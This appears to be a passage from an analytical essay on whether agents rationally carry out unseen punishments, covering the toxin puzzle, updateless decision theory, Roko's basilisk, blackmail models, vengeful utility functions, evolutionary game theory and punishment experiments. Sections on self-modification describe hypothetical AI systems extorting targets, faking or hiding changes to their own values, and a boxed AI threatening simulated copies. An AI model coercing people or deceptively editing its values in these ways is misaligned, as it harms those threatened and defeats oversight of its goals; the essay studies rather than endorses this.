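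Gauthier thought that this division made rationality self-defeating. Gauthier (1994), *Assure and Threaten*, replies to the toxin puzzle by imagining that you could satisfy the billionaire by spending the night tied to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin in the morning. You would surely agree to this for a million dollars. Making up your mind to drink must then be at least as sensible, since it gets you the same money without a night on the couch. Gauthier thought it mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin.

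In this paper Gauthier decided that the same reasoning doesn't justify carrying out threats. He compares two stories about farmers. In one, your neighbour will help with your harvest this week if you sincerely assure him that you'll help with his later. You are about to sell your farm and move to Florida, so once he has helped you, helping him would only make you worse off. Gauthier says you should help anyway, because you still end up better off than if you had never given the assurance and had harvested alone.

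In the other story, your neighbour plans to stop sharing the upkeep of a lane you both use, and you threaten to let it fall into ruin if he does. He stops helping anyway. Without the threat, you would have maintained the lane alone, which you still prefer to having no lane. Carrying out the threat therefore leaves you worse off than if you had never made it. The same is true in the running example, where punishing gives you -4 and keeping quiet would have given you 0.

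Someone who still held the 1984 view could reply that the threatener knew the risk, and may have expected three refusals in ten but still judged the threat worthwhile. Gauthier answers that the threatener made the threat believing it was the best course, and now knows from the refusal that this belief was mistaken. The farmer whose neighbour turns up to help has not learned that he was mistaken, because his assurance had the effect he wanted.

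Under Gauthier's test, it can also be irrational to keep an assurance that was worth giving. Gauthier supposes that exchanging help has a 0.8 probability of being worth 8 to you and a 0.2 probability of being worth nothing, while going without help is worth 5. The exchange is worth 6.4 on average, so you would like to promise your help whatever happens. But if it turns out to be worth nothing, keeping the promise leaves you worse off than if you had never made it, so by the test you should break it. Your neighbour can see this. He gets 10 if you return his help, 0 if you don't, and 9 if he never helps you. A promise you will keep with probability 0.8 is worth 8 to him on average, so he doesn't help. Finkelstein uses risky cases like this to argue that the important distinction is between plans with sure payoffs and plans with risky ones, and that threats and assurances can be either kind.

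Gauthier did leave some room for threats made as part of a policy. A firm might have a policy of retaliating against competitors who cut their prices. A particular act of retaliation may lose money, but the firm may still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. Suppose a threatener with such a policy makes ten threats, and seven targets comply. It gains 70 and loses 12 by punishing the other three, so it is 58 ahead. Gauthier excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, whose execution would lose the threatener more than the whole policy could gain. If one of the three punishments would lose it 100, the threatener would be better off without the policy, so it can't rationally carry out that punishment or sincerely threaten it.

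According to Finkelstein, Gauthier later accepted that the appeal to policy fails as well. If the first threat fails, the policy has produced no benefits to offset what the threatener loses by punishing, and none are guaranteed to follow. The threatener can foresee this before adopting the policy.

Both versions of Gauthier's account also depend on his stipulation that you are a poor deceiver and your neighbour is a good judge of sincerity, so only a sincere commitment will work. A bluffer that seven targets in ten believed would be 70 ahead rather than 58. Finkelstein argues more generally that if bluffing were rational, a rational target would know this and believe no threats, so a bluff would be pointless. This may well be true between perfectly rational agents, but it shows only that bluffs fail between them and doesn't give them a reason to punish. They might have no use for threats,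 which Gauthier also thought possible.

### Sealed orders

In Britain, nobody can check whether the prime minister intends to retaliate if an attack destroys the government. Each new prime minister handwrites letters to the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines, with orders for that situation. These "letters of last resort" stay in a safe aboard each submarine, and officials destroy them unread when the prime minister leaves office.

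If a commander opened the letter and launched the missiles, everybody left alive would know about it, so the retaliation would not be an unseen punishment. Only the prime minister's decision about whether to order it is hidden.

A prime minister writes the letter before any attack, but this doesn't avoid Kavka's problem, in which the agent has to act after deterrence has failed. No enemy will ever read the letter, so its wording can't deter anyone. The wording makes a difference only if the bombs have already fallen. A prime minister who cares only about consequences should therefore write whatever would be best in that situation, which may well be an order not to retaliate.

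Deterrence survives because a potential attacker has to guess whether Britain would retaliate. The submarines are good evidence that it could, and the harm would be so great that even a modest probability of retaliation should deter most attackers. Whether it matters what a particular prime minister writes depends on how the attacker guesses. If it relies on what leaders in general would do, one leader's secret decision not to retaliate does not weaken deterrence. But if its analysts are good at judging individual character, they may recognise a leader who would write "do not retaliate".

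### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Decision theorists disagree about what this point about prediction implies for rational choice. In causal decision theory, the standard account, an agent compares acts by what each would cause. After a refusal, punishing would give the agent a payoff of -4 and not punishing would give it 0, so an agent following this theory does not punish unless it has bound itself beforehand.

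The main alternatives to causal decision theory came out of cases where one agent's choice is correlated with another's. Suppose you play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself. You each get $10 if you both cooperate and $1 if you both defect. If only one of you defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. A causal reasoner treats the copy's choice as fixed, sees that defecting pays more whatever the copy does, and defects. The copy does the same, so each gets $1. But you and the copy are certain to choose alike, so the only possible outcomes are $10 each and $1 each.

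Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who founded the forum LessWrong, proposed timeless decision theory to deal with such cases, and later developed functional decision theory with Nate Soares. An agent using functional decision theory treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure that may also be running elsewhere, for instance in a copy of the agent or in the mind of someone predicting it. It picks the output that would have the best results everywhere the procedure matters. Updateless decision theory, proposed by the cryptographer Wei Dai, goes further. An agent using it picks the policy that looked best before it learned anything about its situation, and follows that policy even after learning that it is in a situation where the policy loses.

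In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks you for $100. Paying now gains you nothing, but before the toss a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless reasoner pays.

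Punishing a refusal can have the same structure. Suppose the target predicts the threatener's policy perfectly and responds in its own best interest. If the policy is to punish refusals, the target complies and the threatener gets 10. If the policy is never to punish, the target refuses and the threatener gets 0. An updateless reasoner chooses the first policy. If the prediction is imperfect and the target refuses anyway, the reasoner still punishes at a loss of 4, much as it would hand over the $100. Gauthier's 1984 position was close to this. In 1994 he objected that a threatener should take account of what it has learned from the refusal, which an updateless reasoner deliberately doesn't do.

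An updateless reasoner still does not punish every refusal. It punishes only if the target's behaviour depends on the reasoner's real policy rather than its stated one. Let *a* be the probability that the target complies with a committed threatener, and *b* the probability that it complies with a bluffer. In the running example, the committed threatener's expected payoff is 10*a* - 4(1 - *a*), or 14*a* - 4, and the bluffer's is 10*b*.

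| Target complies with a committed threatener (*a*) | Target complies with a bluffer (*b*) | Committed threatener expects | Bluffer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 8.6 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 8.6 | 9 |

When the target can't tell a committed threatener from a bluffer, *a* equals *b*, and the bluffer does better by the amount the committed threatener expects to lose by punishing. This is true even if the target is easily frightened, as in the last row. An updateless reasoner has more reason to punish than a causal one only if *a* and *b* differ, so a target's gullibility gives it no extra reason, even if the target complies nine times in ten.

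### Roko's basilisk

The best-known argument about carrying out a punishment nobody will see appeared on LessWrong in 2010, in a post by a user called Roko. He suggested that a powerful future AI might punish people who had known they could help bring it about and had not done all they could. Anyone who thought of this in advance would have an incentive to help. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing it would supposedly put you in danger. Roko meant it as a reason not to build an AI that pursued humanity's idealised values in a utilitarian way, since such an AI might reason like this, rather than as an appeal for donations.

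In this case the AI making the threat doesn't exist yet when the target chooses, so it can't send a message, give a demonstration or sign a contract. The target has to work out the threat for itself. It also can't see whether the AI would follow through, because by the time the AI could do so, the target will already have spent its life helping or not helping.

Commenters mostly rejected the argument, usually objecting that the punishment would waste resources. Once the AI exists, it has what it wanted, and torturing people for their past decisions won't make it exist any sooner. An AI that reasons causally would therefore have no reason to punish anyone. It also couldn't commit to the punishment in time, because the people it wants to influence would have made their choices before it could act.

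Roko relied on timeless decision theory to get around the objection. If a person, Alice, knows the source code of a future agent, Bob, then her decision depends on what Bob's code would do, and Bob may have reason to be the sort of agent that punishes. Yudkowsky, who developed the theory, answered in 2014 that applying it requires far more knowledge than Alice has. For two agents to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each must know a good deal about how the other reasons. As far as he could tell, nobody on Earth knew enough to make themselves vulnerable to this sort of blackmail, even if they tried.

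He also pointed out that a blackmailing AI would much rather have people believe in the punishment than spend resources on it, which is the case in the last row of the table. A person who has heard an informal argument that some future AI might punish her will react the same way whether or not the AI is committed, because she can't tell from the argument which is true. So *a* equals *b* however frightened she is, and the AI does better by not carrying out the punishment.

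Some people who accept these decision theories think that distant agents could cooperate using fairly general reasoning about each other, but such reasoning may not be enough for extortion. Two cooperators both gain from understanding each other, so both can work at it. A target gains nothing from becoming a better judge of its extortionist, and is safer staying ignorant. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would put that much effort into giving a blackmailer an incentive to carry out its threats.

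Another weakness of the basilisk is that its threat must come with a promise that those who comply will be safe. The target can imagine other future AIs that would punish people for helping the wrong one. To the extent that these seem about as likely as the basilisk, the target is in as much danger if it complies as if it refuses. Those who worry about the basilisk reply that it is more probable than these alternatives because more people have thought of it. But an idea's popularity in the 2010s seems weak evidence about the motives of an agent that doesn't yet exist.

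Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years. This made the post famous and led many outsiders to think LessWrong's users believed its argument. He later said he had thought the original argument was obviously wrong, but had worried that some variant might work and didn't want people spreading ideas of that kind.

### The baron and the countess

Blackmail looks much more effective if the target can read the blackmailer perfectly. *The Blackmail Equation*, a LessWrong post reporting a model that Yudkowsky presented at a workshop, describes a baron and a countess who have had an affair. The baron demands money from the countess and threatens to reveal the affair. Each would lose 100 if it were exposed, and the payment would transfer 10 from her to him. The countess can pay or refuse. The baron chooses among four tactics, each specifying what he'll do if she pays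 and what he'll do if she refuses.

| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she does not pay | Her best reply | Result (baron, countess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Silent | Reveal | Pay | (10, -10) |
| Not-a-word | Silent | Silent | Do not pay | (0, 0) |
| Anti-blackmail | Reveal | Silent | Do not pay | (0, 0) |
| Blabbermouth | Reveal | Reveal | Do not pay | (-100, -100) |

To evaluate a tactic, the baron assumes that the countess will correctly see him as someone who uses it. Blackmail gives him the most, so he adopts it and she pays. Revealing the affair is a visible punishment, but the model doesn't depend on its visibility. The countess pays because she predicts what he would do, and the table would be the same if he threatened to hurt her in a way she could never detect.

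In this model it doesn't matter how much the punishment would hurt the baron. *The Blackmail Equation* points out that he could add a promise to burn down his palace and boil himself in tar, as long as he could commit to it, since he will never have to do it. This depends heavily on the countess being a perfect reasoner. If the baron has any doubt about her, the threat is worth less to him the more the punishment would hurt him. If there is one chance in a hundred that she refuses, the ordinary threat is still worth 9.9 - 1 = 8.9 to him, but a threat that would lose him 10,000 if he carried it out is worth 9.9 - 100, or about -90.

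The model works because the baron's tactic can depend on what the countess does, while she has to treat his tactic as fixed and make the best of it. *The Blackmail Equation* calls his position a superior epistemic vantage, and notes that two agents can't both hold it over each other. The countess's brother, an archduke, could hold it over the baron. If he announced that he would shoot the baron for blackmailing her, the baron would have to treat the archduke's tactic as fixed.

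A commenter asked what would stop the countess from committing never to respond to blackmail. If the baron knows she has such a policy, he gets -100 by threatening and following through, and 0 by keeping quiet, so he keeps quiet. Another commenter thought that whoever commits first wins, provided the other side learns of it in time. If the countess learns that the baron has already committed, her refusal comes too late to change his mind, and she loses 100 by refusing.

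Others objected that the order of events shouldn't matter to agents like these. An agent can follow the rule of doing whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to, even if it never thought about the case beforehand. A countess with this rule refuses the baron even if she has never considered blackmail before. A baron who can read her well enough to exploit her can also tell that she would refuse, so he has no reason to commit himself to blackmail.

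Whether a policy of refusal is worth having depends on how many threateners it would deter. Suppose a target in the running example meets 100 potential threateners. If they know that it gives in, all 100 make their demand and the target loses 1,000. If they know that it refuses, those who were only after its money leave it alone. If five threaten and punish it regardless, at 50 each, it loses 250. Refusal is the better policy as long as fewer than 20 of the 100 would do this. One commenter suggested an exception, in which the countess would give in only to blackmailers who would have threatened even a known refuser. Others might then turn themselves into such blackmailers to take advantage of it, so the commenter excluded anyone who had done that on purpose. The countess would need to know her blackmailer's history very well to apply this rule.

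There is no accepted theory of which side gets to treat the other's policy as fixed. Yudkowsky argued in 2010 that a well-designed agent would accept mutually beneficial deals with distant agents and ignore their blackmail. He called this the obvious answer but admitted that nobody had proved it formally. If the baron and the countess both stick to their policies, he reveals the affair and they each lose 100.

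### How good the prediction has to be

Real targets have some ability to tell what an agent intends, but not a perfect one. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, replaces the billionaire's perfect knowledge of your intentions with a lie detector. Wapner cites current estimates of 0.7 to 0.8 for both the probability that it recognises a true statement and the probability that it recognises a false one. If both are 0.75, somebody who sincerely claims to intend to drink the toxin has a 75% chance of getting the million, compared with 25% for somebody who makes the claim falsely. Sincerity is then worth an extra $500,000 on average, before subtracting anything for the illness. If the detector were no better than chance, sincerity would be worth nothing extra. Wapner concludes that the action the model recommends is irrational and so useless to a rational player. Kavka's difficulty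 remains, because even with an excellent detector the reward is only for the intention.

For an updateless threatener, a target that complied whenever a detector of this quality indicated commitment would be good enough. It corresponds to the middle row of the earlier table, where commitment is worth 6.5 and bluffing 2.5. But the punishment in that example is cheap. If it cost 40 instead of 4, commitment would be worth 7.5 - 10 = -2.5, and the threatener would do better to bluff. In general, if the detector is right with probability *s* about both types and punishing costs *c*, commitment beats bluffing only when

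*s* > (10 + *c*)/(20 + *c*).

The required accuracy is about 0.58 when the punishment would use 4 units of the agent's resources, 0.83 for 40 units, and 0.99 for 1,000. The more an agent says it will use on an unseen punishment, the better its target must be at telling whether the threat is sincere before the agent has any reason to mean it. The agent must also know that the target is this accurate, because it will bluff if it mistakes a perceptive target for a poor judge.

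To predict whether a threatener will follow through, the target must have observed something that would have looked different if the threatener were bluffing. A copy of the threatener can examine itself, and old friends and enemies can sometimes judge each other well enough, though probably not with 99 percent accuracy. Prediction is hardest for a target much less capable than the threatener, because a clever enough bluffer can make everything the target examines look as it would if the threatener were committed. The boxed AI may be able to predict nearly everything Dave will say, but it would have a reason to torture his copies after he refuses only if Dave could predict what it would do.

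## Utility functions that would make an agent punish unseen

A threatener that honestly says it finds refusal terrible could have any of several utility functions, and only some of them would make it punish a target where nobody can see. It might hate the refusal itself, a refusal going unpunished, breaking its word, or others thinking it weak, or it might enjoy the target's suffering. An agent could have several of these motives at once, but their effects are easier to see separately.

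In the running example, compliance is worth 10 to the threatener, refusal is worth 0, and punishing a refusal takes resources worth 4. The table shows how each motive changes these payoffs when nobody else will ever observe the punishment. Each letter stands for the strength of a motive, in the same units as the payoffs.

| What the agent cares about | If it punishes after a refusal | If it does not | Does it punish? |
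|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal itself, at 1,000 | -1,004 | -1,000 | No |
| A refusal going unpunished, at *u* | -4 | -*u* | If *u* is above 4 |
| Breaking its word, at *w* | -4 | -*w* | If *w* is above 4 |
| The target's suffering, at *s* per unit | 50*s* - 4 | 0 | If *s* is above 0.08 |
| Others thinking it weak, at *d* | -*d* - 4 | -*d* | No |

### Hating refusal

"Non-compliance is extremely bad for me" most naturally means that the agent assigns very low utility to the refusal itself. As the first worked example showed, this gives the agent no reason to punish, because nothing it does afterwards can undo the refusal.

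The agent's hatred strongly affects what it does beforehand. It now prefers compliance to an unpunished refusal by 1,010 instead of 10, so it would give up as much as 10.1, up from 0.1, to make compliance one percentage point more likely. This gives it about a hundred times as much reason to lie, forge evidence and stage frightening displays. Like destroying money, these efforts show how much the agent wants compliance, but not whether it would punish a refusal.

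If the target is still refusing but could change its mind, hurting it might get the agent what it wants. This only works if the target notices the punishment, so an unseen punishment wouldn't help.

### Hating an unpunished refusal

An agent that hates refusals going unpunished is a committed type if the feeling is strong enough. With *u* = 6, it gets -4 by punishing and -6 by not punishing. A contract with a penalty of 6 for failing to punish would give the same payoffs, but here the penalty is part of the agent's own utility function. The agent needs no auditor, because its utility depends on what happened to the target and not on what anyone believes happened.

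An agent that values punishing may still not carry out the punishment it threatened. If any punishment satisfies it, it will choose the one that requires the least sacrifice. It might give up 0.1 to inflict a harm of 1, and a target that expected this would refuse to comply, because complying would lose it 10 and refusing only 1. To make a severe punishment likely, the agent's utility function must also assign more value to harsher punishments.

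### Hating to break its word

An agent that hates breaking its word has to carry out the full punishment it announced, not just a token one. A target can also obey this agent more safely than any other threatener, because the agent would presumably keep its promise to leave a compliant target alone.

The feeling has to be stronger when the threatened punishment takes more resources. With *w* = 6, the agent would carry out a punishment that takes 4 units of its resources but abandon one that takes 40. It can also avoid this problem by making a vague threat, such as "You will regret this", which commits it to very little.

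A preference for keeping promises may not extend to threats. Breaking a promise lets down the person it was made to, who could have released the promiser from it, whereas the target of a threat would gladly release the threatener. An agent could therefore honour every agreement it makes and still feel no discomfort about dropping a threat.

### Enjoying the target's suffering

If the agent gains *s* for every unit the target loses, the full punishment gives it 50*s*, which exceeds the cost of 4 when *s* is above 0.08. This is fairly mild malice, about a twelfth of the agent's concern for itself. But the calculation is the same if the target has complied, so an agent that simply enjoys the target's suffering will punish in either case, and the target gains nothing by complying.

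The pleasure of punishing can support a threat only if it depends on the target's refusal. *Equilibrium vengeance* (Friedman and Singh, 2009) models such a taste. A person who has been wronged gets extra utility *v* ln *h* from inflicting harm *h*, and loses *c* for each unit of harm. Each further unit adds less utility than the last, about *v*/*h*, so the person stops when this gain equals *c*, at *h* = *v*/*c*, having lost *v* in total.

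In the running example, 50 units of harm cost 4, so *c* is 0.08. An agent with *v* = 4 would inflict exactly 50. An agent with *v* = 1 would sincerely want revenge but stop at 12.5, even if it had threatened 50. The target should comply with this second agent only if its credence in follow-through is above 10/12.5, or 0.8. If *v* is below 0.8, the harm is less than 10, so the target should refuse even if it is certain of punishment.

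Some avengers also want the victim to know who hurt them and why. A punishment the target never learns of would not satisfy them.

### Hating to look weak

When nobody can see whether the agent punishes, punishing doesn't change what others think of it, so it doesn't affect whether the agent suffers *d*, the disutility of being thought weak. Punishing only lowers the agent's utility by 4. This agent is a reputational type, and it would rather give up a little utility for convincing evidence of a punishment that never took place than punish unseen.

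The result changes if the agent counts itself among the observers. An agent that hates thinking of itself as weak knows whether it punished, so it will punish in secret when *d* is above 4, unless it is good at deceiving itself.

### What else the resources could do

The cost of 4 applies if the agent would otherwise put the resources to some ordinary use. If it has a better use for them, it will punish only if it values punishing more than that use. A better use might be making later targets more likely to comply, for instance by paying for better propaganda.

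The agent that puts a disutility of 6 on an unpunished refusal avoids that loss by punishing the present one. With a later target, it gets 10 from compliance and -4 from a refusal, which it would punish, a difference of 14. The agent therefore does better by leaving the present refusal unpunished if the same resources would raise the next target's probability of complying by more than 6/14, or about 0.43. That is a lot to expect with one target, but with a hundred later targets, raising each one's probability by half a percentage point would be enough.

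If the agent also loses 1,000 units of utility from each refusal, the difference between compliance and refusal by a later target becomes 1,014. Prevention is then better than punishment if it raises the next target's probability of complying by more than 0.006. Extreme hatred of refusal, the threatener's stated reason for punishing, therefore makes it less likely to punish whenever it has a way to prevent later refusals.

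A rich agent could both punish a refusal and take precautions against future ones. Punishing would then displace only the least valuable other use of its resources, which might be worth very little. But an agent that regards every refusal as a catastrophe would keep adding precautions long after a calmer agent had stopped, so it may need to be very rich before it has anything to spare for punishment.

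### Adding a taste for revenge

A threatener might try to acquire a willingness to punish if having it is useful before the target has chosen. Kavka thought a person could attempt this by re-education. A software agent might be able to do it by editing itself.

An agent would ordinarily have a strong reason not to tamper with its values. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, and that they will want to protect those functions. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) explains that an agent best maximises its current utility function by continuing to pursue it instead of a different one. If a system that cares about books lets an arsonist persuade it to value burning them, it will do terribly by its original standard.

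The talk allows three exceptions. Two are unlikely to matter much: a utility function that refers to its own stored value, and one so large that the system would like to free up the memory. The third came from Carl Shulman. In a conflict, an agent could add a term to its utility function that values retribution against whoever harms it, even at a cost to itself, and then reveal the change to its opponent. The new function would work as a commitment and deter the opponent.

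A threatener has reason to adopt a utility function that would make it punish unseen only if it expects the new function to produce better results by the standards of the old one. That will rarely be true unless it cares how other agents will treat it and they can at least partly observe its utility function. An agent powerful enough to take what it wants doesn't need to influence how others treat it, so it can keep its existing values.

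An agent could serve its old values better by adopting vengeful new ones, because the benefit comes from the target's response to the utility function itself. If the agent kept its old utility function and planned to act vengefully anyway, it wouldn't want to follow through once the target had refused.

How much does the target have to see? Let *b* be the probability that it complies with the unmodified agent, which never punishes and so expects 10*b*. Let *g* be the probability that the target notices the new term. Suppose it complies whenever it notices, and otherwise treats the agent as it would have treated the old version. The modified agent then gets compliance with probability *b* + *g*(1 - *b*) and punishes all refusals, so its expected gain from the change, by its old standards, is

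14[*b* + *g*(1 - *b*)] - 4 - 10*b* = (1 - *b*)(14*g* - 4).

This is positive when *g* is above 4/14, or about 0.29, however timid or stubborn the target would otherwise have been. If punishing reduced the agent's payoff by *c* instead of 4, the threshold would be *c*/(10 + *c*), or 0.8 when *c* is 40. A taste for revenge therefore has to be much easier to see when acting on it reduces the agent's payoff that much more.

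Self-modification is the most promising way for a threatener to commit itself to an unseen punishment, because the target needs to see only the threatener's utility function. This assumes the threatener can overcome the problems with showing its source code.

A target that can edit itself could respond by giving itself a disutility of 45 for giving in to any threat. Compliance would then be worth -55 to it and punishment only -50, so it would refuse even when certain of punishment, and a threatener that could see this would have no reason to threaten it. If both sides change themselves without seeing the other's change, both lose, as the baron and the countess do when neither gives way.

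### Faking the change, or undoing it

A threatener that only needs the target to believe its values have changed would prefer not to change them. Suppose the target complies with probability 0.9 when the threatener appears to have a taste for revenge. As in the earlier comparison of committed threateners and bluffers, a real change is worth 8.6 to the threatener by its old standards, and an undetectable fake is worth 9.

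Faking saves the threatener little, so a small chance of being caught is enough to discourage it. If the target sees through the fake one time in twenty, and then refuses, the fake is worth 8.55 and the genuine change is slightly better. But if the threatener loses 40 by punishing, the genuine change is worth only 5, while the fake is still worth 8.55 at the same detection rate. The target would have to catch the fake nearly half the time to make the genuine change the better choice. A powerful threatener can lose little by inflicting even a terrible punishment, but when it would lose a lot, an apparent desire to inflict the punishment deserves more suspicion.

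A threatener that has genuinely changed its utility function won't want to undo the change afterwards. Once it has the new term, with a disutility of 6 for an unpunished refusal, it can foresee that deleting the term would leave the refusal unpunished. Its current values rate that outcome at -6, against -4 for punishing, so it keeps the term. Its resistance to having its values changed, which made the original modification look strange, now gives it a reason to keep the modification.

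The old version of the agent could get around this by hiding a routine that restores its former utility function a week after the target's deadline. The modified agent would have good reason to look for the routine and remove it, but it might fail. Even a target that read the agent's values perfectly at the deadline could then be wrong about whether the agent would punish. Repeated self-modification also makes it harder for a target to learn from the agent's past conduct.

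### Anger as a commitment

People can't edit their utility functions, but they may have been born with a taste for revenge. The economist Robert Frank argued in 1988 that emotions can act as commitments. Someone who flies into a rage when cheated may retaliate even when doing so leaves them worse off, and other people who know this will hesitate to cheat them. The angry person wants revenge for its own sake, even if anger evolved because it deterred people, so they might punish in secret, where deterrence is impossible.

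Economists use the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed in 1992, to explain how a taste for revenge could spread. In this approach, people act rationally on their preferences, and preferences spread according to the material payoffs they bring. The pleasure of revenge can therefore influence a person's decision to punish, but it isn't counted among the payoffs that determine which preferences become more common.

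Güth and Yaari assumed that people could recognise one another's preferences. In the running example, a target complies when it recognises that a threatener is vengeful, so the vengeful threatener gets 10, while a threatener that wouldn't punish gets 0. Vengefulness becomes more common even though punishing always loses the threatener 4, because recognisably vengeful people seldom have to punish.

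This advantage disappears when targets can't recognize which threateners have a taste for punishing. Targets then treat all threateners alike, so those without the taste do better, as unidentified bluffers do, and their share of the population grows.

Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo established the general point in a 2001 paper, as did Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya in another that year. Ely and Yilankaya showed that when players cannot observe each other's preferences, a stable mix of preferences can produce only outcomes that are Nash equilibria of the game played for material payoffs. This is because a newcomer who cares only about material payoffs is treated like everyone else. If the others are not making the best material reply to that treatment, the newcomer does better than they do and its preferences spread.

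Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya confirmed this in a more general model in 2007. They also found that when preferences are observable, a stable outcome must be efficient. People can therefore keep up behaviour that would be a material mistake if their preferences were hidden, but only when others can observe those preferences.

The theorem still allows a population of vengeful threateners to persist with their preferences completely hidden. In the Nash equilibrium where the target always complies, threateners never have to punish, so a taste for revenge does not put them at a disadvantage.

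But a few mistaken refusals can undo this arrangement. If one target in a hundred refuses by mistake, vengeful threateners average 9.86 per encounter and the others average 9.9, so the vengeful slowly become rarer. Once they make up less than a fifth of threateners, targets that know the proportions have a credence in punishment below the break-even value of 0.2, and they start to refuse on purpose.

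### Partial observation and small groups

People can partly tell how vengeful others are. Friedman and Singh ask whether vengeance can survive if people often get this wrong. In their game, one player can trust another, who then either cooperates, so that each gets 1, or cheats, taking 2 and leaving the first player with -1. A betrayed player can retaliate by giving up some of their own payoff. Players sometimes act by mistake and sometimes misjudge whether someone is vengeful. Friedman and Singh find that in the long run, either only unvengeful players survive and nobody gains from trust, or vengeful and unvengeful players coexist and both benefit.

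Observation can be imperfect, but it has to be informative. Dekel and his co-authors found that if players occasionally receive a signal that fully reveals an opponent's preferences, some strict Nash equilibria (those in which any player who deviates does worse) can stop being stable, however rare the signal is. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that this depends on the quality of the signal. When the signal is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium remains stable no matter how often players receive it. A threatener that constantly talks about its feelings may be sending signals that are almost uninformative.

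Friedman and Singh also cite the economist Larry Samuelson's observation that evolution favours those who can appear more committed than they are. Even where people judge tempers accurately, someone slightly less vengeful but still frightening enough to deter others will lose less through revenge and do slightly better. Over many generations, this could erode the taste for revenge.

Vengeful preferences can survive in a different way in small groups. Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, assume that nobody can recognise a vengeful person, partly because everyone who might receive a bad offer has a reason to pretend to be vengeful. Each player proposes a division of 2 units to each other member of the group, offering either an even split or the tiny share *ε*. The responder can accept the offer or reject it, which leaves both with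 nothing. Vengeful responders reject the tiny share.

In a group of ten with *ε* = 0.1, where one member is vengeful and everyone makes the unfair offer, the vengeful member rejects nine offers and so gives up 0.9. But each of the others loses 1.9 when the vengeful member rejects their offer, while the vengeful member's own nine offers are all accepted. The vengeful member ends with 17.1 and each of the others with 16.1. In general, Huck and Oechssler find that when the group has fewer than 2/*ε* members, here 20, vengeance spreads from any starting point until enough members are vengeful to make fair offers the safer choice. In larger groups, vengeance may die out if it starts out rare.

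*Equilibrium vengeance* gives the intuition that in small groups a vengeful person can damage others' fitness more than their own. In the running example, if the target is one of the threatener's *N* - 1 rivals, a punishment of 50 lowers the rivals' average by 50/(*N* - 1), which is more than the threatener's loss of 4 if the group has at most 13 members. The advantage is only relative, and it disappears if the target is an outsider the threatener doesn't compete with.

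*The Evolution of Reciprocal Preferences in a Haystack Model* reaches a similar conclusion for people who interact in separate groups, even randomly formed ones. A preference for punishing can survive even if nobody observes it, though it either dies out or takes over the whole population. People who like to reward kindness help the preference for punishing spread. The result requires players to adjust their behaviour to the group they are in.

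That requirement shows why hidden preferences differ from hidden punishments. Huck and Oechssler's players can't tell who is vengeful, but they know how many vengeful people there are, and they see when someone rejects their offer. If every punishment were unseen, people would have little evidence that their group was dangerous, and so little reason to treat anyone better. A vengeful person in a small group would still gain by secretly weakening rivals, but would gain just as much by weakening those who had done what they asked, so this advantage favours indiscriminate spite over a taste for punishing refusal.

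Anger could still lead people to punish unseen if it evolved when others usually found out who had punished whom. Ancestors who could seldom be sure of keeping a secret would have lost little by punishing in anger without considering whether anyone would know, and they may have passed that temper on to people who now have much better opportunities to act unobserved.

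## What people do when their punishment is hidden

Many people will pay to punish someone who won't find out about it, at least when the amounts are small. Economists have tested this in games played for money, mostly without any spoken threat. One player behaves selfishly, and the experimenters see whether others will give up their own money to reduce that player's earnings. If people punished only to influence someone, they would stop when the punishment was hidden.

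### Punishment revealed too late to matter

*Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* (Fudenberg and Pathak, 2010) reports an experiment with 132 people recruited from universities around Boston. In each round, a computer sorted them into new groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared project. Every contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the group gained from contributions, but a purely selfish player would make none. Everyone then saw what the others had contributed and could give up tokens to remove three times as many from another member.

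In the ordinary version, players learned after each round how much punishment they had received. In the hidden version, they learned only their total after ten rounds, and never found out which rounds it came from, so punishing someone couldn't improve their behaviour during those rounds. People who punish to improve others' later behaviour, whether for their own benefit or for someone else's, should punish less in the hidden version.

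Players punished slightly more when their punishment was hidden. Averaged over all rounds, the share of players who punished was about 13 percentage points higher in the hidden version, and players spent about a third of a token more per round. One summary sentence in Fudenberg and Pathak's manuscript states the reverse, but the regression and conclusion both indicate that hidden punishment was, if anything, more common. In the hidden version, nearly a third of players still punished someone in the last round. Fudenberg and Pathak conclude that people enjoy punishing, and they count anger and a desire for retribution as kinds of enjoyment.

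The evidence that people punish more when their punishment is hidden is weaker than the evidence that they still punish. Only two of the six sessions used the ordinary version, and one of those took place on a day when contributions were low in both versions. People also differed a lot. In each set of ten rounds with hidden punishment, between 15% and 50% of players never punished anyone.

Players in the previous experiment changed groups every round, so they had little to gain from changing anyone's behavior. *The joint benefits of observed and unobserved social sanctions* (Glöckner, Kube and Nicklisch, 2014) reports an experiment in which groups of four stayed together for all ten rounds, which gave players more reason to punish visibly. The 92 participants, mostly students in Bonn, assigned an average of 1.29 punishment points when targets found out at once and 1.51 when targets found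 out only after the last round. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only seven or eight groups per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In both experiments, the targets eventually learned their totals. A punisher could look forward to that moment or hope that the target would behave better outside the laboratory. Neither motive applies if the target never sees the punishment.

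### Punishment the target never discovers

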